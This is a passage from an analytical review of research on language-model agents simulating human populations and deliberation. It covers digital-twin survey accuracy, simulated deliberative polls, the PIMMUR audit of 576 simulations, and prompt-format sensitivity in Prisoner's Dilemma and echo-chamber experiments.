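In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) assumed that every participant was an agent and tested whether the agents influenced one another. One test checked whether an agent's next ten posts moved closer in meaning to the posts among its previous ten that had received the most votes. Another compared an agent's 20 posts before and after it commented on someone else's post. In both tests, the movement was about what chance would produce. The forum also developed no lasting leaders.

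This seems to contradict the experiments in which agents readily follow a majority, but in those experiments an agent sees its peers' answers immediately before it responds, whereas a forum agent may have no record of an earlier vote or comment when it writes its next post. Li and colleagues also measured the overall meaning of posts, and this measure, like Reza's similarity scores, can miss a change of opinion. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites evidence that agents do shift towards content that receives upvotes, which may conflict with Li and colleagues' findings.

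Human involvement makes all these findings harder to interpret. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that well-connected agents interact mostly with poorly connected ones, which is unusual in human networks. A few automated accounts commenting on thousands of posts could produce this pattern. An agent whose owner dictates its posts won't adapt to other agents, even if the underlying model is easily influenced.

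## Simulated people compared with real ones

An agent that stands in for a person can answer questions alone, as in a poll, or discuss them with other agents, as on a jury. Showing that agents answer a poll as people do doesn't establish that they also discuss as people do. Suppose that 60 of 100 simulated residents support a new road, the same share as in the real town. Discussion might leave support at 60 on average, as in Choi and colleagues' counting model, or raise it to 69, as in Okawa's. The poll is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy can't be used to predict which will happen.

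### Copies of 1,052 Americans

Joon Sung Park, who led the Smallville study, later built agents of real individuals. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The interviewer followed a script by sociologists about people's lives and views on current issues, and added its own follow-up questions. To create an agent, a program put one person's whole transcript into the prompt of a language model, originally GPT-4o, and told the model to imitate that person.

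The people and their agents then completed the same tasks. They answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and attitudes, and filled in a personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games and took part in five experiments from earlier research. Two weeks later, the people repeated all of this, because few people answer a long survey the same way twice. Park and colleagues scaled the agents' accuracy to this consistency:

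normalized accuracy = share of a person's answers that the agent matched / share that the person repeated two weeks later

On the survey, agents matched 68.85% of people's answers and people repeated 81.25% of their own, a ratio of 0.85. Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), a Chinese article on simulation companies, describes this result as 85% similarity to people's later answers, but the agents got nearly a third of the answers wrong. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71, so the interview added 0.14. The interview also improved predictions of personality, but not of choices in the games.

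Four of the five effects tested appeared among both people and agents, and the fifth appeared in neither group. Effect sizes in the two groups had a correlation of 0.98, but this depends heavily on one experiment, whose effect was 9.45 for people and 12.59 for agents. Across the other four, the correlation was 0.75, and the agents' effects were roughly two to nine times as large as people's.

In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5. Agents built from interviews matched 69.4% of survey answers, hardly more than before, although the researchers also removed 27 questions that resembled ones in the interview. Adding the person's answers to other survey questions raised accuracy by about three points. More information about the person seems to have helped more than a much newer model did.

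The revision also measures how simulated people differ from real ones as a group:

| Measure | Agents given demographics only | Agents given interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two answers | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Typical size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

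Simulated people vary less than real people, and their opinions fit together more neatly. Simulated conservatives, for example, hold fewer liberal views than real conservatives do. This matters for discussion because people who disagree on one issue but agree on another have more reason to listen to each other than people who disagree on every issue.

Training on human data reduces these distortions. Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a model with downloadable weights, on the participants' own answers. Across eight measures, this closed a median of 69% of the gap between agents given only demographics and real people, while prompting Opus 5.5 with interviews and surveys closed 53.5%. In the economic games, the fine-tuned model made smaller errors than the prompted agents, but it did so by predicting the same choice for nearly everyone.

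Agents given richer information about a person also resemble that person more closely. With demographics alone, agents agreed with the person they represented 61% of the time and with a generic simulation 75% of the time. With interviews and surveys, they agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the generic simulation 64% of the time. The people themselves repeated 80% of their answers when asked again. However, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which "digital twins", agents modelled on real individuals, did not yet reproduce those individuals' views.

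### Results that a model could not have read

A language model may do well on an old survey because its training data included the results. The most favourable test that addresses this problem is *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). It covers 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated how people would respond under each condition, and the researchers compared the simulated effects with the real ones. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, so memorised findings can't explain it.

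The predictions were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. In a second collection of 15 very large studies, correlations were lower but comparable to those of experts' pooled forecasts. As in Park's experiments, however, the simulated effects were consistently too large. GPT-4 was therefore better at predicting which message would work best than how much difference it would make.

That limits what a researcher can do with the simulation. To have a good chance of detecting an effect of size d (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of the answers), an experiment needs about

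n = 16 / d²

people in each group. If the true effect is 0.2, it needs 400. If a simulation makes the effect look 4.9 times larger, as the agents in Park's revision typically did, the formula asks for only 17, and the experiment will almost certainly miss the effect.

Simulated respondents have matched real ones less well in opinion polls. Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) conclude in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that digital twins estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they report that simulated respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look almost universal.

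Simulated people match real ones more closely on familiar questions. Morris, Leff and Enns, in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, found that a system called THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Neither more data nor newer models solved the problem. Morris and colleagues published the report with Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the result.

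An accurate total can also hide large errors within subgroups. Morris and Leff (2026) report in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* that their first tests came within four points on frequently asked political questions, but the error within subgroups averaged 10 points and could reach 30 for the smallest. If a simulation overstates support by 10 points among one half of the population and understates it by 10 among the other, the total is exactly right. Such errors may not matter for a poll that needs only the total, but they will distort a simulated discussion, because its course depends on who holds which opinion.

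*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) is more encouraging about new questions. It compares a small model, trained to imitate European populations, with Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, which had a few examples in their prompts. The measure of error is

total variation distance = ½ × sum over all answers of |simulated share − real share|

A distance of 0.05 means 5% of the simulated respondents would have to change their answers to match the real distribution. On opinion surveys, the distance was about 0.06 for all three models. On new questions, it was 0.047 for the specialized model, 0.037 for Opus 5 and 0.033 for Opus 5.5, so specialized training gave no advantage there over a large general model given examples. The models also scored 81% to 84% on predicting the direction of differences between groups, where a simulation that showed no differences would score 50%.

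Simulated Koreans did far worse on the same kind of test. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6-sol 640 fictional profiles based on census data and asked eight policy questions from national surveys, each with two options. Within demographic groups, the share choosing an option differed from the real share by an average of 29 percentage points. On one question, all the personas chose promoting flexible work for parents over raising parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of the public. In 110 comparisons where one real group favoured an option more than another group did, the personas got the direction right in 49 and reversed it in 51.

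Expanding the profile from four demographic facts to a full biography did not help. Averaged over the eight questions, the gap from the public was 41 points with no persona, 30 with the four facts and 31 with the biography. Park's interviews improved accuracy because they contained information about a real person, whereas a fictional biography contains only what a person or model would predict about someone with those characteristics.

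Despite their profiles, the personas also varied less than real people, so a group of such agents contains less disagreement than its list of members suggests. When Jang and colleagues used the original questionnaires, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same first and second answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents with the same characteristics.

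### Personas in discussion: the findings of 2024

Studies from 2024 found that agents often don't keep to their assigned personas in conversation. *Systematic biases in LLM simulations of debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues) had agents debate as members of opposing political camps. According to Jang and colleagues' summary, the agents drifted towards the underlying model's position whatever politics they had been given. *Simulating opinion dynamics with networks of LLM-based agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues) found that networks of agents moved towards the scientific consensus. A simulation with this tendency can't represent a public in which many people go on rejecting the science.

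*Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024) looks more closely at how personas fail. The researchers gave GPT-3.5-Turbo agents different nationalities and had them discuss questions on international relations in groups of five. Each agent answered privately before and after the discussion. The researchers kept only agents whose first answers were consistent with real surveys from the country they represented, so the personas started out reasonably accurate.

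Of the agents that began as the only dissenter in a debate, 53% gave a different private answer afterwards. So did 46% of the agents in the majority of four, and 29% of agents in groups where all five had started in agreement. Many of these changes therefore had nothing to do with outvoted members giving in, so the 53% is not by itself evidence of strong conformity. The experiment had no control in which agents reconsidered alone.

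Other failures are harder to attribute to random variation. The agent that opened the discussion sometimes changed its position after learning only which nationalities were present, before anyone else had spoken. In 3.1% of debate messages, an agent claimed a nationality that wasn't its own. After debates, 15.6% of private answers were ones that nobody in the group had given before or during the discussion. Telling agents to defend their opinions made the last two problems worse. When agents were told to collaborate instead, the figures were 0.3% and 8.9%.

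### Newer models with a no-peer control

GPT-3.5-Turbo is long out of date, but Jang and colleagues found related problems when they tested six models, including GPT-6-sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1. They gave the agents personas and put them in groups of six, with three on each side of a question. Each agent spoke once per round for three rounds and could read the whole discussion. The researchers also asked the agents privately for their positions before the discussion and after each round, and kept these answers out of the conversation.

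Between 35% and 50% of the agents changed sides, and most of the evenly divided groups ended with a clear majority. The transcripts looked like good discussions. Agents responded to one another more as the rounds went on, and by the end each had given nearly twice as many different reasons as at the start.

Jang and colleagues then ran the same agents as "sealed monologues", in which each agent spoke three times but read only its own earlier messages. In five of the six models, the groups ended with almost the same average balance of opinion as after a real exchange. Asking the private question again without any speaking changed 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers and left the groups close to evenly divided. So the movement came mostly from agents producing arguments, whether or not anyone else was there. Peers did change the side of about one agent in every three groups, beyond the variation between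 repeated runs, mainly on the one question that had divided the personas from the start.

The final balance of opinion also depended little on how a group was split at the start. On six of seven questions, groups that started all on one side, all on the other or evenly split ended close together, on the side that most personas had chosen when asked alone. On five of the seven, the real population's opinion lay outside the range of these final balances. Taubenfeld and colleagues had described much the same drift towards a model's own preference two years earlier.

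Adding one line to the prompt that restated an agent's starting position could prevent most changes of side. About half the agents changed sides without that line, and far fewer did with it, in all six models. This supports the explanation that Qian's results suggested, that agents keep to an answer when they can see it in their own record. A choice that a designer may not think important can therefore affect whether a simulated public looks open-minded or stubborn.

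Training on human data might give better results, but the evidence for this comes from separate answers, and Park and colleagues' fine-tuned model was never used in a discussion. Even if a model has learned what people think at one moment, it may not predict what would change their minds.

### A deliberative poll and its simulation

In 2017, South Korea convened a panel of citizens to consider whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Members answered one survey at the start, another after receiving information and a third after three days of deliberation. This kind of event, called a deliberative poll, is a rare chance to compare a simulated discussion with a real one at each stage.

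Jang and colleagues created 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey. Each agent had one person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then talked in 83 groups of six. The table shows the share in favour of resuming construction among those who chose a side.

| Stage | Real panel | Agents, range across six models |
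|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 28.7–89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0–63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6–49.1% |
| After monologues instead of discussion | – | 27.9–48.6% |

After discussion, all six simulations had a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the panel's recommendation. Earlier, information had slightly increased support among the real panel but reduced it in five of the six models. With Qwen-3.8-flash, support fell from 89.0% to 61.4%, close to the panel's 59.3%, so someone who checked only that stage would have called the simulation a success.

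When asked directly, without a persona, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction. Giving the plant a fictional name brought no model more than two points closer to the real result. Prior knowledge of an outcome can make a simulation look better than it is, but it did not do so here.

Jang and colleagues also showed agents an argument against their current position and varied only its stated source. In every model, fewer agents changed sides when the argument came from "another participant" than when it had no source. When the prompt presented it as the agent's own earlier statement, 81% to 93% changed sides. The agents thus gave the least weight to other participants, whom a deliberation is supposed to make them listen to. Influence also seems to work differently in groups that include both people and agents. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) cites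 an experiment in which people were six times more likely than agents to change one another's opinions, while the agents, running on GPT-4 and Llama 2, changed their own views more often.

The comparison is limited partly because the real panel heard experts, questioned them and had moderators, while the agents had only summaries and five facts about the people they represented. Jang and colleagues also turned off the models' reasoning. Nobody has published the individual answers from the later surveys, so people may have changed their minds in opposite directions and left the total stable. And because the total barely moved, a simulation in which no agent changed its mind would have predicted the effect of the deliberation almost perfectly. A poll in which discussion changed the balance of opinion would better test whether agents can predict such a change.

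Rathje and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, studied an online society of 33,299 chatbots. The bots formed communities with others that used the same language, and English-speaking bots also grouped with those that posted similar content. People also group with others like themselves. The resemblance is real, but very different processes can produce the same pattern, as the separate districts in Schelling's model show, and researchers can't use the result to predict how a particular human community would react to anything.

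### The market for simulated people

Investors are already backing companies in this field, though these questions remain unsettled. According to Huxiu's article, Simile is valued at $2 billion and Aaru at nearly $1 billion. Park founded Simile with Michael Bernstein and Percy Liang, who both co-wrote the study of 1,052 people with him. Robb Willer, another co-author, owns shares. Park and colleagues say they designed the study and collected the data before the company was founded, but made the revisions afterwards.

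Simile follows the method of that study and tries to reproduce individuals in detail from in-depth interviews. For the American pharmacy chain CVS, it created 400,000 digital twins to help patients take their medicine more reliably. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Paying 400,000 people that much would cost $24 million, so a panel of this size may well contain less information about each person. If so, the study's accuracy figures would not apply to it. The company's products also do not use the study's agents, since participants consented only to their use in academic research.

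Aaru, which prioritizes speed, builds simulated populations from public and licensed data and models how groups affect one another. Its clients include McDonald's and the accounting firm EY. According to Huxiu, Aaru repeated a complex EY survey in one day, and its results closely matched the original. This is useful evidence about speed, but it shows only that the system can reproduce an existing survey.

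Aaru also forecast the 2024 US presidential election and got it wrong. A single forecast, right or wrong, is weak evidence of how good a method is, since a coin toss picks the winner of a two-party race half the time. To tell skill from luck, a client would need many forecasts, with probabilities, that the company recorded before the events.

Other organizations emphasize interaction or scale. Artificial Societies, a British company that employs the first author on the study of 33,299 chatbots, lets agents influence each other and observes how they respond to a product or marketing campaign. MatrAIx, a research project led by Harvard and MIT, has assembled 8.3 billion personas, about one for every person alive. In 400 controlled tests, its agents behaved as their personas specified 91.5% of the time. This figure measures how closely the agents follow their descriptions, which they could do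 perfectly even if no such people existed.

### Rehearsing what nobody can try

The main arguments for simulating people are speed, cost and access. A survey that takes weeks with real people can take a day with simulated ones, and a company can question the same simulated customers about a hundred versions of a product without respondent fatigue. The argument is strongest where an experiment on people would be impossible or unethical. For example, a government that can't impose a policy on half the country as a test can run a simulation once with the policy and once without it.

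In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market in which companies develop AI models, an evaluator tests them, and customers, investors and a regulator respond. Language models played the institutions, while fixed rules determined how customers behaved. When the evaluator kept its test questions secret, the scores on most tests moved closer to how satisfied customers were, but on a few they moved further away. Dave and colleagues call the simulation a "hypothesis generator rather than a predictor". This possible side effect of secrecy is worth checking in real markets even if the simulated one is wrong in many details.

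Ashokkumar and colleagues' study supports similar uses before an experiment, such as pilot testing or choosing which of many messages to try on people. Mistakes in the simulation do little harm at this stage because real participants still determine the result, but they are much more harmful when the simulation replaces those participants.

The main objection is that matching past surveys doesn't show an ability to predict new events. The evidence supports part of this objection. GPT-4 predicted the results of experiments it could not have read about, so success doesn't always come from memory. But those experiments were of a familiar kind, in which individuals read something and answered questions about it. THESEUS did worse when the question was less familiar. Public debates are harder still to predict because the outcome also depends on who speaks to whom and what they find convincing,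 which the Shin-Kori simulations got wrong.

A fairer test for companies would use deliberative polls that haven't happened yet. Before the participants meet, the company would submit its forecast, along with the result of the same agents speaking in monologue. The organizers could then compare the participants' final answers with the forecast, the monologue result and a prediction that discussion changes nothing.

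## Audits of simulated societies

Comparisons as direct as the one with the Shin-Kori panel are rare, so some researchers have begun to audit the simulations. They look at how the simulations' makers checked the results, and they rerun the simulations with changes that should not affect the results.

### How researchers check their simulations

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 papers in which language-model agents interact to represent human behaviour. The review includes Smallville but not Park's copies of 1,052 Americans, because those agents never interact. The search ended in March 2025, and one person coded all the papers.

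The counts below come from the preprint of the review *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). Most papers used more than one kind of check.

| Kind of check | Papers out of 35 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to a well-known social pattern | 20 | Agents in a simulated epidemic stay at home, as people did during COVID-19 |
| Comparison with human data | 16 | Simulated posts set beside real ones from Twitter |
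| Judgement by experts, crowdworkers or a language model | 14 | Crowdworkers rate how believable the agents are |
| Comparison with another simulation | 6 | Shopping agents set beside earlier shopping agents |
| Internal consistency | 4 | A simulated war rerun with the countries' real names |

Fifteen of the papers used only subjective checks, which usually meant that someone looked at the output and found it plausible. This is weak evidence because people are bad at telling a model's text from a person's. When researchers measured the text itself, they found that the agents' messages were longer and more polite than people's.

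Even a comparison with human data can test the wrong thing. Suppose a team simulates a social network to find out how a new feed would change arguments between users, and shows that its agents' posts use much the same words as real posts. The feed's effect depends on who replies to whom and when, so similar wording is little evidence that the simulation gets that effect right. Larooij and Törnberg therefore ask for human data on the outcome the simulation is supposed to explain. They also ask for results from several runs.

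Even before language models, researchers who built agent-based models, in which many simulated individuals follow rules, often invented the rules without data. Other researchers could almost never reproduce the results, and some findings turned out to be software bugs. Larooij and Törnberg give three reasons why language models may make matters worse. First, nobody can trace a reply through billions of parameters the way anyone can read the rule in Schelling's model, and the same prompt may produce a different reply next time. Second, language models misrepresent social groups, often as stereotypes, and may repeat a social science finding from their training data instead of producing it through interaction. Third, they sometimes make things up, especially in unfamiliar situations, which are often the ones researchers most want to explore.

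Cost is also an obstacle. According to the preprint, most of the papers relied on a single run, and none varied its settings enough to show which settings mattered.

### The PIMMUR principles

In a much larger audit, *The PIMMUR Principles*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) judged 576 simulations by six principles, whose initials spell PIMMUR. The simulations came from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026.

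| Principle | What it requires | An example that breaks it | Studies that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ from one another | Agents choosing friends have only a name and a number of friends | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | The prompt reports the choices of ten peers who don't exist | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they have learned | Each agent in a rumour chain just rephrases the last message | 83.5% |
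| Minimal-Control | Prompts don't ask for the behaviour under study | A study of belief in fake news tells agents to show confirmation bias | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment is testing | The prompt lists who is friends with whom and asks for a "negative or positive" opinion | 37.7% |
| Realism | Claims about people rest on data from people | Researchers compare a simulated network only with a mathematical model | 36.1% |

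Minimal-Control and Unawareness are easy to confuse, but a neutral prompt can still describe an experiment so famous that a model recognizes it. How much control is too much depends on the research question. Making most agents selfish would spoil a study of how people in general share money, but not a study of how selfish people share it.

Only 14 of the 576 studies met all six principles, and 91.1% clearly broke at least one. These figures make the studies look worse than they are, because a study in which each agent acts only once automatically breaks the Memory principle, even if its question needs no memory. But the compliance rates leave out studies that didn't report enough detail, and those may well be the less careful ones. Practice doesn't seem to have improved since Larooij and Törnberg's earlier review, which found comparisons with human data in 16 of 35 papers (46%). Zhou and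 colleagues, using different rules, accepted such a comparison in 36% of studies.

The principles apply only to claims about people. A researcher studying how agents themselves behave, as in the naming game, doesn't need the agents to resemble people.

### Recognizing the experiment

To test Unawareness, Zhou and colleagues gave each study's instructions to six models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, and asked what the simulation was about. An answer counted only if it named the phenomenon and described how it works. The models succeeded in 65.2% of cases.

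The recognition rate depends on the subject. The models recognized 91% of simulations of public goods games, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot, 84% of those on conformity and peer influence, 44% of group deliberations and 25% of open-ended societies. An agent in an Asch-style conformity experiment is therefore much more likely to run on a model trained on descriptions of its situation than an agent in a simulated town.

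Zhou and colleagues conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable, since older models recognized 50.8% of simulations in a pilot review. But the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the different selection of papers could explain some of the increase.

A model that can name an experiment when asked may not think of it while taking part, but there is some evidence that this happens. In a simulation of friends and enemies, agents cited the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory of social balance while deciding whom to like. Knowing what an experiment tests affects human subjects too. Zhou and colleagues cite a 1959 study by Martin Orne in which an effect appeared only among people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

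Recognition also explains some results better than others. Agents that recognize a coordination game may settle on a common letter because they know that players of such games usually do. But knowing the game gives them no reason to prefer M to Q, so recognition can't easily account for the bias that Ashery and colleagues found.

### Prompts that steer

The same six models read the prompts again, this time looking for instructions that could push agents towards the behaviour under study. On average they flagged 50.6% of the prompts, but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72% and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27%. Human experts checked 33 of the simulations. A common measure of agreement between two judges is

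κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The models' agreement with the experts ranged from 0.24 for Gemini to 0.61 for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. The models often objected to personality traits, which the experts considered a normal part of a persona.

The 50.6% figure is therefore a rough estimate, and it measures something milder than Zhou and colleagues' summary suggests. They write that these prompts determined the outcome in advance, but the models assessed only whether a prompt could steer the agents. In studies of persuasion and debate, 6% of simulations passed. Many debates assign agents a side to defend, which would undermine a conclusion that agents spontaneously split into camps but not one about which arguments win.

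### Five reruns

Zhou and colleagues repeated five published simulations with and without the design features they had criticized, to test whether those features produced the results.

| Simulation | What they changed | Original design | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news spreading among 30 agents | Removed the instruction to show confirmation bias | 56.1% of agents believe it at the end | 32.8% |
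| Friends and enemies among three agents | Agents infer relationships from conversation instead of reading a list | 60.7% of groups balanced | 34.4% |
| A message passed along 15 agents | Removed the words "as accurately as possible" | Meaning fades slowly | Meaning fades faster |
| Following the majority | The agent talks with its peers instead of reading a tally | Odds of switching 1.54 times as high as in the new design | – |
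| Growth of a network of 300 agents | Agents choose friends after a conversation instead of by number of friends | A few agents have very many friends | The same pattern |

(A group is balanced if, for example, everyone is friends, or two friends share an enemy.)

Zhou and colleagues' results mostly show such group effects becoming weaker, although they write that the effects often vanish or reverse. Without the instruction, a third of the agents still believed the fake news, but belief disappeared in nearly all simulations with false scientific stories. The odds of switching were 1.54 times as high after reading a tally as after a conversation, so if 30% of agents switched after a conversation, about 40% would switch after reading a tally. The pattern in the growing network persisted in full under the new design.

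The message chain is the least convincing case. Zhou and colleagues report that agents without an instruction distorted messages about as much as agents told to be "as inaccurate as possible". They base this on the lack of a statistically significant difference between the two groups. But the estimated difference was 0.044, while the difference between uninstructed agents and those told to be accurate was only 0.011. If both numbers are on the same scale, the uninstructed agents behaved more like those told to be accurate, and the larger difference missed significance only because its estimate was less precise.

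The friends-and-enemies result has a different weakness, which is that it has two possible explanations. Hiding the list of relationships lowered the share of balanced groups by 26 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to agents no longer recognizing Heider's theory, but hiding the list also kept agents from knowing which others were enemies, and an agent needs to know that to take a side between them. An experiment that kept the list but disguised its purpose would separate the two explanations.

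The fake-news rerun is therefore the clearest demonstration, since it removed a single instruction. Belief still fell by 16 points when Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with reworded prompts. However, they chose the five studies partly because each broke a principle, so the reruns can't show how many of the other 571 simulations would change. The first four also ran on GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4o-mini. Nobody has tested whether the newer models, which recognize experiments more often, behave differently as a result.

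Zhou and colleagues suggest testing this with models trained only on texts that predate the experiments, such as Talkie-13B, whose training data ends around 1930.

### One persona in three formats

A simulation can satisfy all six principles and still produce results that depend on how someone typed the prompt. Ye, Cao and colleagues tested this in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players secretly choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 points and the other gets none. The agents played ten rounds and could see what happened in earlier ones.

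Ye and colleagues gave every agent the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and stays competitive. They wrote it three ways, as plain sentences, a bulleted list and a small table. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain sentences, 23.0% with the bulleted list and 97.0% with the table.

The bullets and the table contain the same four phrases, and the table only adds labels such as "Goal" and "Style". Cooperation still differed by 74 points between them, so changing the layout and adding a few labels was enough to change how much the agents cooperated. Comparing the bullets with the plain sentences is a weaker test of layout because the wording also differs.

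Cooperation dropped by 75.2 points from plain sentences to bullets, with a confidence interval of 62.0 to 88.3. Ye and colleagues used 30 pairs of runs, so the interval implies a standard deviation of about 35 points across pairs. A researcher who ran each version once could have seen cooperation collapse completely or hardly change. This is a reason to distrust the single runs that Larooij and Törnberg found in many papers.

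Some of the drop could also be technical. The program recorded a defection if it couldn't read an agent's answer after a second attempt, so a layout that made answers harder to read would appear to make agents less cooperative.

### When interaction enlarges a disturbance

Ye and colleagues also wanted to know whether a change of format matters more once agents respond to one another. They first had each agent play four opponents with fixed rules. One always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, and one, known as Tit-for-Tat, copied the agent's previous move. The sensitivity to a format change is the average size of the change in cooperation over these four:

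S(fixed) = ( |Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + |Δ₃| + |Δ₄| ) / 4

S(agents) is the size of the change when two agents play each other, and the effect of interaction is

A = S(agents) − S(fixed)

Interaction enlarges the disturbance when A is positive and shrinks it when A is negative. The change from sentences to bullets gives A = 0.752 − 0.271 = 0.481 for GPT-5.2 and A = 0.013 − 0.101 ≈ −0.09 for DeepSeek V3.2. The table shows the sensitivities in percentage points and includes the results for the change from sentences to a table.

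| Model | Bullets, fixed opponents | Bullets, two agents | Table, fixed opponents | Table, two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Ye and colleagues emphasize the bullet format, where interaction enlarged the change for three models and shrank it for DeepSeek. The results for the table format are at least as important. With GPT-5.2, the table changed cooperation by 59 points against fixed opponents but by only one point between two agents. Interaction can therefore enlarge the effect of one format and almost cancel the effect of another, even in the same model. The table may make an agent exploit opponents that never retaliate, which it doesn't meet when it plays a copy of itself.

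The enlarging effect is probably somewhat overstated. When two agents play each other, both have the new format, but against a fixed opponent only one player does. The average also includes the opponent that always defects, against which cooperating never helps a player and the format may make little difference. Giving the bullets to only one of two agents would show how much of the effect comes from interaction. Neither problem can explain a fall from 59 points to one, so the results show that tests on single agents can badly mispredict how a pair will behave.

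Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the game in moral terms, as a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person, raised cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents by 19.3 points. Presenting the history of the game differently changed cooperation by at most 6.2 points.

### An echo chamber of 100 agents

In the second test, Ye and colleagues placed a larger group of 100 agents on a simulated social network. Each agent had about eight neighbours and a fixed opinion on regulating AI. Over 15 rounds, active agents could post, share or answer a neighbour's post, or stay silent. The personas were written either as bullet points or as prose.

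With GPT-5.2, the format hardly affected what agents did, since they chose the same kind of action 99.7% of the time. It did affect whom they addressed. With prose, agents directed 5.15 percentage points more of their interactions at people with other opinions. (Ye and colleagues also report that agents chose the same target only 55.1% of the time, but this figure counts ordinary posts, which have no target, as disagreements.)

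To measure how strongly the network divided by opinion, they used

r = (share of interactions within the same opinion − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

If 25% of interactions would stay within one opinion by chance and 55% do, r is 0.4. For GPT-5.2, r was 0.194 lower with prose than with bullets. It was 0.035 lower for Gemini and didn't change detectably for Claude or DeepSeek V4 Flash. However, DeepSeek's raw share of interactions within one opinion was 7 percentage points higher with prose. Whether prose strengthens an echo chamber can therefore depend on both the model and the measure.

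Changes to the simulation itself had more consistent effects. Making agents active more often increased r for all four models, by 0.07 to 0.11. Showing them ten recent posts instead of five made little difference. Because the agents' opinions were fixed, the test measures who talks to whom, not whether talking makes them more extreme.

### Matching the claim to the checks

Ye and colleagues turned these findings into TRAILS, a list of things to vary in a robustness audit. It separates changes in how a prompt presents the simulation, such as layout, wording or the order of instructions, from changes in the simulation itself, such as the model, the agents' memory, the network or the number of agents. In Flint and colleagues' word games, changing the number of agents was enough to reverse some biases.

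An accompanying form, the Social Simulation Audit Card, has five steps:

1. State the claim and what would have to stay the same for it to survive.
2. Decide which changes correspond to something in real life and which don't.
3. Choose the changes, models and number of runs before seeing any results.
4. Report how much each change affected the outcome.
5. Limit the claim accordingly.

The second step matters because a result that depends on the simulation's setup isn't always faulty. If agents cooperate more when a game sounds like a moral choice, the same may be true of people, and the claim should include that condition. But writing an agent's personality in bullet points has no counterpart in people, so a claim that fails without the bullets is an artefact. On the card, a claim is robust if it survives the changes, scope-limited if it holds only under some realistic conditions, implementation-sensitive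 if it depends on choices like layout, and inconclusive if the evidence is too thin. Ye and colleagues judge their own finding of stable cooperation to be implementation-sensitive. They rate their echo chamber claim inconclusive because nobody had defined how divided a network must be to count as one.

Stronger claims need more checks. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), an earlier paper by Ye and colleagues, distinguishes three levels of claim. Someone who uses a simulation to find ideas should at least show that the result doesn't come from one prompt, one random run or one model. A claim about why something happens also needs tests that vary the agents, their memory, the rules of interaction and the network. A claim about what a policy would do needs the most checks, since readers may take it for a forecast.

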